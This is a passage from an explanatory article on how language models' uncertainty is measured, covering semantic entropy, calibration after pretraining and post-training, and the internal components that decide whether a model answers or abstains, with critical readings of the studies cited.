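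Semantic entropy takes about 5 to 10 times as much computation as a single answer because it requires generating extra responses, according to *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026). Comparing the responses takes further computation. Ten responses form 45 pairs, although Farquhar and colleagues save work by comparing each new response with only one member of each existing group.

Many samples are also redundant, because a model that usually answers Porto will keep doing so. Park and Cho reduce this redundancy by lowering the probability of any token that would make the new response resemble an earlier one. This distorts the distribution of responses, so they correct it by weighting each response by its original probability divided by its altered one. On four sets of questions, their method matched or beat the alternatives and found more distinct answers with the same number of samples.

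### Estimates from the model's activations

Predicting semantic entropy from the model's internal activations during a single response takes less compute, because multiple samples are needed only to train the predictor. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes that could predict semantic entropy before the model had generated its first token. These probes also transferred better to new kinds of questions than probes trained directly on whether answers were right. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) reports that both linear probes and small neural networks can recover semantic entropy, with better results in the model's later layers.

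Liang and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether an answer was right, first using only features of the meanings in 20 samples, then adding token probabilities, and then adding the network's hidden states. For one Qwen2.5 model on trivia questions, the AUROC rose from 0.871 to 0.884 and then to 0.908. On questions about less well-known subjects, it rose from 0.922 to 0.929 and then to 0.965. The gains were smaller for the other two models, and close to zero on multiple-choice questions. Most of the usable information was therefore already in the sampled meanings, but the hidden states helped most with the model's confident errors. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.790 in *Nature*, because the classifiers were trained on labelled answers and semantic entropy is not.

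Huang and colleagues built a system of this kind for customer-support staff at the bank Capital One. A small network reads the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processes an answer and estimates the probability that the answer is correct. If the estimate is too low, the software hides the answer. At one setting, it showed 70.1 per cent of answers, and 95 per cent of those were correct. The bank's data are confidential, so outsiders can't check the result. The abstention also comes from a filter around the model, which still wrote an answer every time.

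### A small-model study with conflicting figures

Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, reports a far larger gap between token-level and answer-level uncertainty in models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, tested on yes/no and multiple-choice questions. In 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and question set, average token entropy was below 0.01 bits whether or not the answer was right. Yet repeated samples often disagreed. In one example, a half-billion-parameter Qwen model answered D with a token entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits.

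These figures can't both describe the same distribution. The entropy of whole responses is the sum of a response's token entropies, averaged over responses, and grouping responses by meaning can't increase it. Mudgal reports an entropy below 0.001 bits for each token and limits responses to 128 tokens, so the total could be at most 0.13 bits. The sampling settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p threshold of 0.95 for all experiments, don't resolve the conflict. When one token has a probability above 0.999, that threshold excludes every other token, so all five answers should have been D.

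Perhaps the five samples came from a different prompt, or the software measured entropy on a different distribution from the one it sampled. The paper doesn't give the prompts or mention the discrepancy, so its claim that token entropy is "blind" in small models can't be used as evidence for either side.

Mudgal also reports accuracy gains of up to 50 percentage points from passing uncertain questions to a larger model, but these gains are weak evidence for the claim. Each combination had only 20 to 50 questions, and the larger model, which received 80 per cent of them in one test, could have raised accuracy on almost any questions it was given. Comparing these gains with those from passing on the same number of randomly chosen questions would have shown how much the entropy score contributed.

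### Errors that repeat

Sampling reveals doubt only when the answers vary. If the engraver was born in Braga but the model answered Porto 98 per cent of the time, the semantic entropy would be close to zero and the semantic confidence would be 0.98. Farquhar and colleagues exclude such consistent errors from their definition of confabulation and acknowledge that their method doesn't detect them. A model may, for example, have learned a common misconception from its training data and repeat it every time.

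Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They called an error consistent if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer. They tested four models on trivia and science questions, evaluating consistent and varying errors separately. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on the consistent ones. A score near or below 0.5 would be expected for a wrong answer that never varies, because its entropy is as low as a typical right answer's, or lower. Some of the consistent errors might vary at a temperature of 1.

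Tan and colleagues tested families of Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models got larger, they made far fewer varying errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. Consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't detect, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. Tan and colleagues did not test whether this continues in the much more capable models of 2026.

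*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could in principle catch a model that is consistently wrong but gives its output a low probability. In tests by Tan and colleagues, however, token probabilities reached an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63 on consistent errors. When all the samples agree in meaning, most of the remaining token-level uncertainty is about wording, which has little to do with whether the answer is right.

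Probes on the hidden states did better, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86 on consistent errors when Tan and colleagues trained and tested them on the same kind of question. Adding a probe on a second model that read the first model's answer gave the best results, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.93. Different models often make different mistakes. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions that a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters consistently got wrong.

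## Does that confidence match how often the answer is right?

An AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy means that a model's doubtful answers tend to be wrong more often than its confident ones. Semantic calibration is a separate property, which AUROC doesn't measure. If a model is semantically calibrated, its answers with a semantic confidence of 0.70 are right 70 per cent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues at Apple, tests many open models for this property and offers a theory of where it comes from.

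The definition uses only the most likely answer to each question. A model is semantically calibrated on a set of questions if, for every level of confidence *q*,

P(the likeliest answer is right | semantic confidence = *q*) = *q*

For example, if a calibrated model gives its best answer a probability of 0.40 on a thousand questions, about 400 of those answers should be right.

### Answers of a single token

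Earlier studies mostly measured calibration on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is one token, such as A or B. The next-token distribution is therefore also the answer distribution. Base models are usually well calibrated on these questions. Nakkiran and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 for the finding that base models tend to be calibrated on the next token. They also cite it for the finding that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of preference alignment, often worsens calibration on multiple-choice questions.

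*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam, using the probability each model gave to the option it chose. When GPT-4 gave its choice an average probability of 0.96, it was right 93 per cent of the time. At a similar probability, GPT-3.5 was right only 55 per cent of the time. The paper described calibration for longer answers as an open area of research, since no single token contains the whole answer.

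### Why training on tokens could calibrate whole answers

In pretraining, the loss on a text is the sum of the negative log probabilities the model gave its tokens. By the chain rule, this sum equals the negative log probability of the whole text, so a method that scores each token also scores the whole response. If the training data contained "She was born in Porto" and the model gave that sentence a probability of 0.20, the loss on it would be −ln 0.20 ≈ 1.61, however the software split it into tokens.

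Suppose now that a base model is overconfident. On one group of questions its best answer has a semantic confidence of 0.70 but is right only 60 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that there is an obvious way to lower the loss, which is to move some probability away from the best answer whenever the confidence is 0.70. If the model moved it from 0.70 to 0.60 and scaled up all other answers to match, two things would happen:

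- On the 60 per cent of questions where the best answer is right, the loss would rise by ln(0.70 / 0.60) = 0.154.
- On the other 40 per cent, the correct answer would become more probable by a factor of 0.40 / 0.30, so the loss would fall by 0.288.

The average loss would fall by 0.4 × 0.288 − 0.6 × 0.154 = 0.023 per question. Training adjusts a model to reduce this loss, so a well-trained base model should already have made the change. An underconfident model could likewise lower its loss by moving probability towards its best answer.

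But the gain shrinks quickly as the error gets smaller. If the best answer were right 65 per cent of the time instead of 60, correcting the confidence would gain only 0.006, about a quarter as much. Training therefore puts much less pressure on small errors than on large ones.

Theorem 7 in the paper makes the argument exact for one kind of change to the model. For each question, the change multiplies the probability of every response that gives the most likely answer by a factor e^τ, then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to one. The factor is 0.643 in the example, and τ may depend only on the semantic confidence. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no change of this kind lowers its average loss, a condition called local loss optimality. This is because the slope of the loss at τ = 0 is confidence minus accuracy. The slope is zero exactly when the two are equal,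 and because the loss curve is convex, a point with zero slope is its minimum. A more general version of the theorem shows that a model is close to calibrated if and only if such changes can lower its loss only slightly.

### Predicting the answer before writing it

The theorem describes a change to the probabilities of whole responses, but a language model can only change its next-token probabilities. To make Porto less likely, it has to start with the first token, before it has written any answer. Theorem 10 shows how large the change to each token must be:

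new P(token) ∝ P(token) × (1 + (e^τ − 1) × *g*)

Here *g* is the probability that the response will give the most likely answer if this token comes next, and the results are rescaled to sum to one.

Suppose the engraver model is right on only 30 per cent of the questions where its confidence is 0.40. To lower Porto from 0.40 to 0.30, the factor e^τ must again be 0.643. The first token changes as follows.

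| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will be Porto (*g*) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.425 | 0.47 | 0.412 |
| Port | 0.325 | 0.62 | 0.296 |
| I | 0.150 | 0 | 0.175 |
| Bra | 0.100 | 0 | 0.117 |

If the sampler then picks "Port", the probability of "o" falls from 0.615 to 0.507. This last adjustment happens mid-word, but it helps correct the model's confidence in the whole answer.

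To make these adjustments, the network must be able to predict its own answers. Before writing anything, it needs a good estimate of how likely it is to answer Porto, and of how each possible first token would change that likelihood. It can make this estimate without having learned where the engraver was actually born. The theory's central claim (Claim 11 in the paper) is therefore that a base model will be semantically calibrated if it can easily learn to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone.

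Only part of this argument is proved. The equivalence between calibration and local loss optimality is a theorem, but the paper assumes that pretraining makes every easily learned reduction in loss. It supports this assumption with a weaker result by Błasiok and colleagues, who showed that if small networks can represent a set of changes, then training slightly larger networks to minimise the loss leaves little to gain from those changes. Theorem 10 proves that a small circuit could make the correction if it received the values of *g*, but a network that could represent a correction might still fail to learn it. Claim 11 combines these steps into one prediction and simplifies them by considering only what the model can predict before the first token. Nakkiran and colleagues label the claim a heuristic.

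The theory also covers only the probability of the most likely answer, because calibrating every answer at once would involve too many possible changes for training to learn. And it applies only to questions that resemble the training data. The paper gives TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, as an example where miscalibration would be unsurprising. A model that has learned a popular error from its training text may be well calibrated at predicting such text but still be confidently wrong about the world.

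*CATTO* (2026), which proposes a training method that controls confidence directly, gives a less optimistic account of pretraining. It argues that a likelihood objective affects confidence only indirectly, so a model can do well on that objective and still be miscalibrated. This is compatible with Claim 11, which predicts calibration only where the model can anticipate its own answers. Measurements are needed to tell whether that covers most questions or only a few.

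### The measurements

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of questions with open answers:

- GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems;
- OpenMathInstruct-2, which consists mainly of competition mathematics;
- TriviaQA, which contains trivia;
- SimpleQA, which contains factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models of 2023 and 2024.

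Each prompt began with five example questions and answers, which led the model to reply in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each question at a temperature of 1, using up to 10,000 questions from each set. Software extracted the final answer from most mathematics responses. For all other responses, the researchers used a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters to reduce each one to a short answer and, on the factual questions, to judge which answers meant the same thing.

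The researchers defined semantic confidence as the largest group's share, and counted the answer as right if that group matched the reference. They summarised the results with a smoothed version of expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so an error of 0.02 means a gap of about two percentage points.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, and they did about as well with full sentences as with single words. This supports the theory, because the models could phrase the same answer in many ways when they used full sentences. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy, so a model that was usually wrong could still have confidence that matched its low accuracy. Even most models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues did not find that calibration improved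 with size, unlike earlier studies of multiple-choice questions.

The errors on OpenMathInstruct-2 for the Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters show how large the differences are.

| Version and response style | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Base, immediate answer | 0.017 to 0.031 |
| Base, with reasoning | 0.20 to 0.23 |
| Post-trained, all three styles | 0.10 to 0.95 |

The error of 0.95 at the top of the last range may be inflated by responses in a format that the software couldn't read. An error that high is possible only if the model is right at most about 5 per cent of the time, because a model that is completely certain of every answer has a calibration error of one minus its accuracy. Even so, the lowest value for the post-trained models is more than three times the highest value for immediate answers from the base models.

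The same limit makes it hard to compare calibration across question sets. An overconfident model that gets 90 per cent of the questions right can have a calibration error of at most about 0.10, while one that gets 30 per cent right can reach 0.70. Post-trained models can therefore look much better calibrated on easy questions even if they answer just as overconfidently.

### What post-training changes

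Most of the miscalibrated post-trained models were overconfident. To find out which stage of training caused the miscalibration, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, one with instruction tuning, and one with instruction tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), another form of preference alignment. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

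This is what the theory would suggest, because instruction tuning uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, and the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. A reward for correct answers is instead highest, on average, when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. Suppose that on some kind of question one answer is right 60 per cent of the time and its only rival is right the other 40 per cent. If the model gives the first answer with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), which is 0.52 at a calibrated *p* of 0.60 and 0.60 at *p* = 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model's confidence towards 1, although its best answer is still right only 60 per cent of the time. DPO rewards preferred responses instead of correct ones, but it also has no term that makes the model's confidence match its accuracy.

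Under the theory, such training removes the reason to expect calibration but need not break it. The abstract of the 2025 preprint attributes the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, while the abstract of the conference version of *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes it to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general. The Mistral comparison fits the preprint's narrower wording better, although it covers only one family of models.

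*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs via Calibration-Aware Reinforcement Learning* found a similar pattern when it compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on tasks where the model has to make a decision. Both improved on the base model. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy more but left the models highly overconfident, while supervised training gave better calibrated probabilities for the token that states the decision. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. It also found that a round of supervised training after reinforcement learning restored calibration on seven benchmark tasks, so the overconfidence may be reversible on other tasks too.

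The chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the assistant, may also contribute to overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense, in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated its effect from that of post-training. They found that instruction tuning itself harms calibration, which is a stronger claim than the Mistral comparison supports, and that the template makes the problem worse. Across six recent open models, confidence in an answer was up to 26 per cent higher when the template presented it as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. Two measurements of the same model's confidence can therefore differ because of formatting alone.

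### Correcting confidence with temperature

Raising the temperature flattens an overconfident distribution. According to *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, choosing a single temperature is the main way to recalibrate language models, but researchers usually evaluate the result on tokens rather than meanings. They fit the temperature on a set of questions with known answers and then keep it fixed. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) uses this method as a baseline on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. These models were chosen because RLHF or DPO had left them notably poorly calibrated, so they can't show how common poor calibration is.

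A lower temperature can also make a calibrated model overconfident. Suppose answers given with a confidence of 0.40 at a temperature of 1, such as Porto, are right 40 per cent of the time. If the system samples token by token at a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities of the two wordings of Porto rise to 0.24 and 0.37, for a total confidence of 0.61. Porto is still the model's best answer and is no more likely to be right, so the model is overconfident by 21 percentage points. The good calibration results for base models apply to samples at a temperature of 1, but many applications use a lower temperature.

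A single temperature also cannot correct errors in opposite directions. With step-by-step reasoning, the post-trained models in the Apple study were underconfident on school mathematics but overconfident on competition problems, so any temperature that improved calibration on one would tend to worsen it on the other.

### Why reasoning breaks calibration

Reasoning disturbs calibration even in base models, which have had no training on preferences or rewards, and the theory predicts that it can. Reasoning helps because it produces answers that the model couldn't have given immediately, but this also means the model can't predict those answers in advance. A model asked for the capital of France can anticipate its answer before the first token, but if a question needs ten steps of arithmetic, the model usually can't tell which number it will reach until it has done them. It then has no good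 estimate of *g* and can't make the correction in Theorem 10.

The base models became underconfident because of how the test scores an answer. Suppose 30 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct number and the other 20 make separate slips that lead to many different wrong numbers. The largest group is correct, but the semantic confidence is only 0.60. If most questions follow this pattern, the largest group is right nearly every time, and the gap between confidence and accuracy approaches 0.40. Nakkiran and colleagues report that this is roughly what happened on GSM8K, where the most common answer was almost always right but often led by only a small margin.

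They also tested the explanation more directly. They trained a small adapter, called a LoRA, on each of five Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. A LoRA adds a limited number of trainable weights to a network and leaves the original weights fixed. Each adapter was trained to read a GSM8K question and immediately produce the answers the original model would give, in the same proportions. The researchers used 50 of the model's own answers to each question as training data, right or wrong, and kept 2,000 questions for testing. If the original model reasoned before answering, the adapter had to give the final number without the reasoning.

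Testing each model with three response styles gave 15 cases. The researchers compared the distance between each adapter's predictions and the original model's answer distribution with the original model's calibration error. The original model was well calibrated where the adapter could predict its answers well. The cases with poor predictions and high calibration error were those with reasoning and the one where the smallest model answered in sentences.

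The last case, the half-billion-parameter model, is the most useful. Reasoning differs from immediate answers in many ways, such as length, so a contrast between the two could have several explanations. This model wrote only a sentence, yet its self-prediction and calibration were both poor. But it is a single case, and all 15 cases come from one model family and one set of questions. The correlation is consistent with Claim 11 but doesn't prove that self-prediction causes calibration.

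### Confidence before and after reasoning

If a model can't foresee its answer, its confidence may become informative only once it has started reasoning. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) studied this in one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they trained further on mathematics in three ways. In supervised training, the model learned to imitate a larger model's solutions, limited to those with the correct final answer. Reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers. In on-policy distillation, the model wrote its own solutions and learned from the larger model's probabilities for each token.

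They measured confidence by how sharply the next-token distribution peaks, not by the probability of an answer, and tested this score before, during and after the reasoning. Before the reasoning, they took the score at the first token and measured how well it separated problems the model would solve from problems it wouldn't. During the reasoning, they cut off any solution whose score fell too low, which helped the supervised version most clearly on competition problems. Afterwards, they averaged the score over each complete solution and took a majority vote among the most confident tenth. The figures below are from the tests before and after the reasoning, averaged over four sets of mathematics problems.

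| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, vote of all solutions | Accuracy, vote of most confident tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence at the first token was misleading if taken at face value, because it was on average higher before problems the model would fail. It still carried information about difficulty, since its AUROC of 0.32 is further from chance (0.5) than 0.64. Once the solution was complete, this model's confidence was the most useful of the four. After distillation, early confidence was informative, but later in the solution the model became more confident in wrong attempts than in correct ones.

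Li and colleagues describe this as a study of calibration, but AUROC and a vote among the most confident solutions both test only whether the model is more confident in correct solutions than in wrong ones. Neither shows whether solutions given a confidence of 0.70 are right 70 per cent of the time. Their results don't contradict the finding that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence, because a model can be far too sure of all its solutions and still be somewhat surer of the correct ones. The averages also give two sets of 30 problems from the American AIME exam the same weight as a set of 500. All four versions start from a model that had already been instruction-tuned, so the study can't show what happens to a base model.

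### What calibration leaves open

A model can be perfectly calibrated and still fail to rank its right answers above its wrong ones, or the reverse. For example, three models could each answer 100 questions and get 50 right. The first always has a confidence of 0.50. The second has a confidence of 0.90 on half the questions and gets 45 of those right, and a confidence of 0.10 on the other half, where it gets 5 right. The third has a confidence of 0.99 whenever it is right and 0.95 whenever it is wrong.

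| Model | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 or 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 or 0.95 | 0.48 | 1.00 |

The first model is calibrated but unhelpful, like the forecaster who says "30 per cent" every morning. The third is badly calibrated, but a threshold between 0.95 and 0.99 would catch every error. Real chat models may be closer to the third. Nakkiran and colleagues cite a study by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh which, according to its title, found that chat models' probabilities are miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions but still predict correctness. Even a model that does well on both measures won't necessarily abstain when its confidence is low, because calibration doesn't determine when it should decline to answer.

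Averages can also hide errors that cancel out. If answers with a confidence of 0.70 are right 80 per cent of the time in geography and 60 per cent in medicine, the model will look perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of both. Someone who asks only about medicine will find it overconfident. The Apple study partly guards against this by testing each of its four question sets separately. Its theory extends to calibration on several kinds of question at once, provided the model can also tell them apart.

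The calibrated confidence is for the most likely answer, which the user may never see. At a temperature of 1, the engraver model names Porto in only 40 per cent of its responses. If it names Braga instead, the 0.40 doesn't directly measure how likely Braga is to be right.

All these numbers depend on which responses count as the same answer. If the question were only which country the engraver came from, the three towns would count as one answer, Portugal, and the confidence would be 0.85. A model could be calibrated about countries but not about towns. If a judge mistakenly treated each town's bare name and a full sentence giving that town as different answers, the measured confidence in Porto would halve to 0.20. Porto would still be the most likely answer and just as likely to be right, so a calibrated model would look underconfident.

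Abstentions cause the opposite problem. In the Apple study, the judge that shortens factual responses is instructed to leave a response unchanged if it doesn't address the question. "I don't know" would then form its own group, which could never match the reference answer. A model that abstained in 45 of 50 samples would have a semantic confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of zero, so an honest admission of ignorance would count as extreme overconfidence. This could inflate the errors of post-trained models on SimpleQA, where the questions are hard and abstention is often the best response. It is less likely to explain the errors on mathematics problems, which ask for a number or an expression.

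## Does a model decide to answer or abstain before its first word?

Calibration doesn't by itself make a model abstain. The engraver model's first chance to abstain is its first token, where "I" leads to "I don't know" and the other options lead to a town. According to the argument for word-level hesitation, even this choice can't be about the whole answer. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides a test of this claim, because it measured whether ten models leaned toward answering or abstaining before they wrote anything.

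### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen and colleagues divide the vocabulary into two sets. Tokens in the abstention set open responses such as "I don't know" or "Unclear from the given context", and the commitment set contains every other token. The commit-abstain margin is the gap between the highest logits in the two sets:

Δ = highest logit in the commitment set − highest logit in the abstention set

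The model computes both logits from the prompt alone. A positive margin means it leans towards answering, and a negative one means it leans towards abstaining.

At a temperature of 1, the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the engraver, the most likely answering token is "She" at 0.425 and the most likely abstaining token is "I" at 0.15, so the margin is ln(0.425 / 0.15) = 1.04. If further training raised "I" to 0.60 and lowered "She" to 0.20, the margin would be −1.10. In a real example from the paper, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had a margin of 3.25 on a question with no known answer, so its top answering token was about 26 times as likely as its top abstaining token.

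The margin differs from the probability of abstaining because it compares only one token from each set. Suppose a model gave "I" a probability of 0.15 and spread the other 0.85 evenly over ten answering tokens. The margin would be ln(0.085 / 0.15) = −0.57, so greedy decoding would abstain, but sampling would produce an answer 85 per cent of the time. The study used greedy decoding for all ten models.

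To choose the abstention tokens, the researchers gave the models 1,000 unanswerable questions held out from the main tests. They collected the first token of every response that matched a typical phrase for declining. Two crowd workers then read each token with the ten tokens after it and judged whether the response declined or answered. The workers agreed in 98.3 per cent of cases. The final list has 17 tokens, including "I", "Sorry", "Unfortunately", "Cannot" and "Insufficient". It leaves out "The", which can open either kind of response. Using other lists of 8 to 36 tokens made little difference to the later analysis of the models' components.

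### What the margin predicts

The models had 3 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. The researchers used 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, and half the questions in each were unanswerable:

- KUQ has open questions with no definitive answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 has questions about a passage that may not contain the answer.
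- MuSiQue has questions that need several documents, one of which may be missing.

On average, the sign of the margin matched the full response in 97.6 per cent of cases. Under greedy decoding, the sign indicates which set the first token comes from, so the first token almost always showed whether the whole response would answer or abstain. The agreement may be slightly inflated because the researchers also classified the full responses by matching phrases, so an abstention in unusual words could count as an answer in both measurements.

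The margin also helped distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions. Its mean AUROC was 0.811 over the 30 combinations of model and benchmark, ranging from 0.640 to 0.913. Yet it was positive on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions, with rates from 11 per cent for one Qwen model to 41 per cent for one Gemma model. Nguyen and colleagues call these cases "unsupported commitment" and argue that the models fail to act on information they already have.

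Some of these cases are debatable. One question that KUQ labels unanswerable is whether data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of multiple sclerosis. A Llama model replied that they can, which may well be true. In another case, a passage about a Scottish election reported that many of Labour's key figures had lost their seats, and the question was whose key figures had returned. A Ministral model replied that Labour's had not. This corrects the false premise, but the researchers counted it as unsupported commitment.

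The models also made the opposite error about as often. The margin was negative, favouring abstention, on 29 per cent of the answerable questions, and for one Llama model on MuSiQue the figure was 74 per cent. So the models often misplaced the boundary between answering and abstaining, rather than simply being biased towards answering.

### The components behind the margin

These models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Every head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the final total determines the logits. The margin is therefore a sum of contributions from individual components:

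Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ

where κ collects a few remaining terms and each *v* is positive if the component pushes towards answering. In the multiple sclerosis example, a single MLP contributed 8.27, which is more than the whole margin of 7.94.

To find the components that affect the margin, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each of 72 to 87 candidates per model. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the training in two ways, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate. They classed a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open under the closing pressure, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed under the opening pressure. The paper calls these components the commit-abstain circuit, and they make up a median of 5.2 per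 cent of a model's heads and MLPs. The sum of their contributions had the same sign as the full margin in 88.4 per cent of cases.

According to the paper, unsupported commitment occurs because commitment builds up in the earlier layers and abstention signals arrive too late to overturn it. The running totals fit this explanation. Even when a model correctly abstained, its total moved towards answering through the first 80 per cent of the layers before turning sharply negative.

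The labels for the two groups are less reliable. The gates depend on the difference between a component's contributions on answerable and unanswerable questions, not on whether it favours answering overall. The paper gives the example of a component that adds 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes towards answering in both cases. By the same rule, a component that adds nothing on answerable questions and subtracts 2 on unanswerable ones would count as commitment-promoting, although it is an ideal abstention signal.

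This may explain a result of the ablations, in which the researchers removed components and measured the effect. Removing the commitment-promoting components made models answer more, although the name suggests they would abstain more. Models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7 per cent of test questions and switched the other way on only 3.4 per cent. The mean AUROC of the margin fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when the researchers removed the same number of random components from outside the circuit. Removing the abstention-promoting group also made models answer more, but lowered the AUROC by only 0.03.

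The amplification results fit the labels better. Multiplying the output of the commitment-promoting components by up to three made the models answer more questions, both answerable and unanswerable. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components had the opposite effect. At a factor of 1,000, amplifying the first group almost eliminated wrong abstentions, while amplifying the second still left many wrong answers. But a factor that large outweighs everything else in the running total, so these results are weak evidence about how the model normally works. The interventions support the finding that a small set of components separates answerable from unanswerable questions. They give less support to the claim that one part of this set promotes answering and the other promotes abstaining.

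### A better policy from the same components

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict from the circuit's contributions whether a question was answerable, and to abstain if the estimate fell below a threshold. On the test questions, it chose correctly 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent when the sign of the margin was used to decide. Wrong abstentions fell from 32.0 to 12.7 per cent of answerable questions.

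A network trained in the same way on random other components averaged only 69.4 per cent, so the information is specific to the circuit. Logistic regression on the same contributions achieved most of the gain, so extracting the information doesn't take a complicated classifier. The margin adds all the contributions into one number, and the classifier does better by weighing them separately. The policy also beat the margin on two benchmarks that weren't in its training data.

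Semantic entropy, by contrast, had a mean AUROC of only 0.53 on these questions. One likely reason is that semantic entropy is low when a model consistently abstains, just as it is when the model consistently gives the same answer.

The policy's gain was largest on KUQ, where accuracy rose from 70.7 to 92.3 per cent. On the other two benchmarks it rose by 7 to 8 points. Questions about the future or unsolved problems are often worded differently from questions with settled answers, so the network's activations may partly reflect the type of question. The study didn't include a classifier given only the question's text, which would have shown how much of the gain comes from these differences in wording.

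### Unanswerable questions and missing knowledge

All these benchmarks test whether a question can be answered, either at all or from the text provided. But the engraver question has an answer, which the model may or may not have learned. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study wrong answers to answerable questions, so their results can't show that a model detects gaps in its own knowledge.

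In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues trained models to estimate, from the question alone, the probability that they knew the answer. This is related to the self-prediction that calibration seems to require. Kadavath and colleagues argued that large models "mostly know what they know". Later researchers trained probes on hidden states to predict whether an answer would be right, and often reported accuracies of 80 to 90 per cent. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, argues that high accuracy doesn't prove self-knowledge. If a test mixes easy questions with questions about events after the model's training, a probe can succeed just by detecting a recent year in the question.

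Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence in *Do I Know This Entity?*. They asked Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of features, they found some features that were active on one group but not the other across all four types of entity. For example, one was active on *12 Angry Men* and another on the invented title *20 Angry Men*.

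Changing these features changed whether the model answered. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-entity feature in the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model, it declined almost every question, including one about where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature made the model invent a birthday for Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously declined to answer a question about. Removing the unknown-entity feature from the model's weights also made it abstain much less. The researchers had found both features in the base model, so post-training seems to have connected an existing signal to declining. The effects were weaker in two larger models.

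*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to the paper, the model declines by default, and known-entity features suppress this default when the question contains a familiar name. The model can hallucinate when the name is familiar enough to suppress the default but the model lacks the particular fact.

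A model can therefore recognise a name without knowing the answer. The forum post *Entity Recognition Feature Steering in Gemma 2 2B* gives an extreme case from a follow-up to the work on Gemma. When prompted in Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked on this false belief. If the engraver were famous for her prints but few texts mentioned her birthplace, a mechanism based on familiarity could push the model towards answering when it should say "I don't know".

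### A model that answers by default

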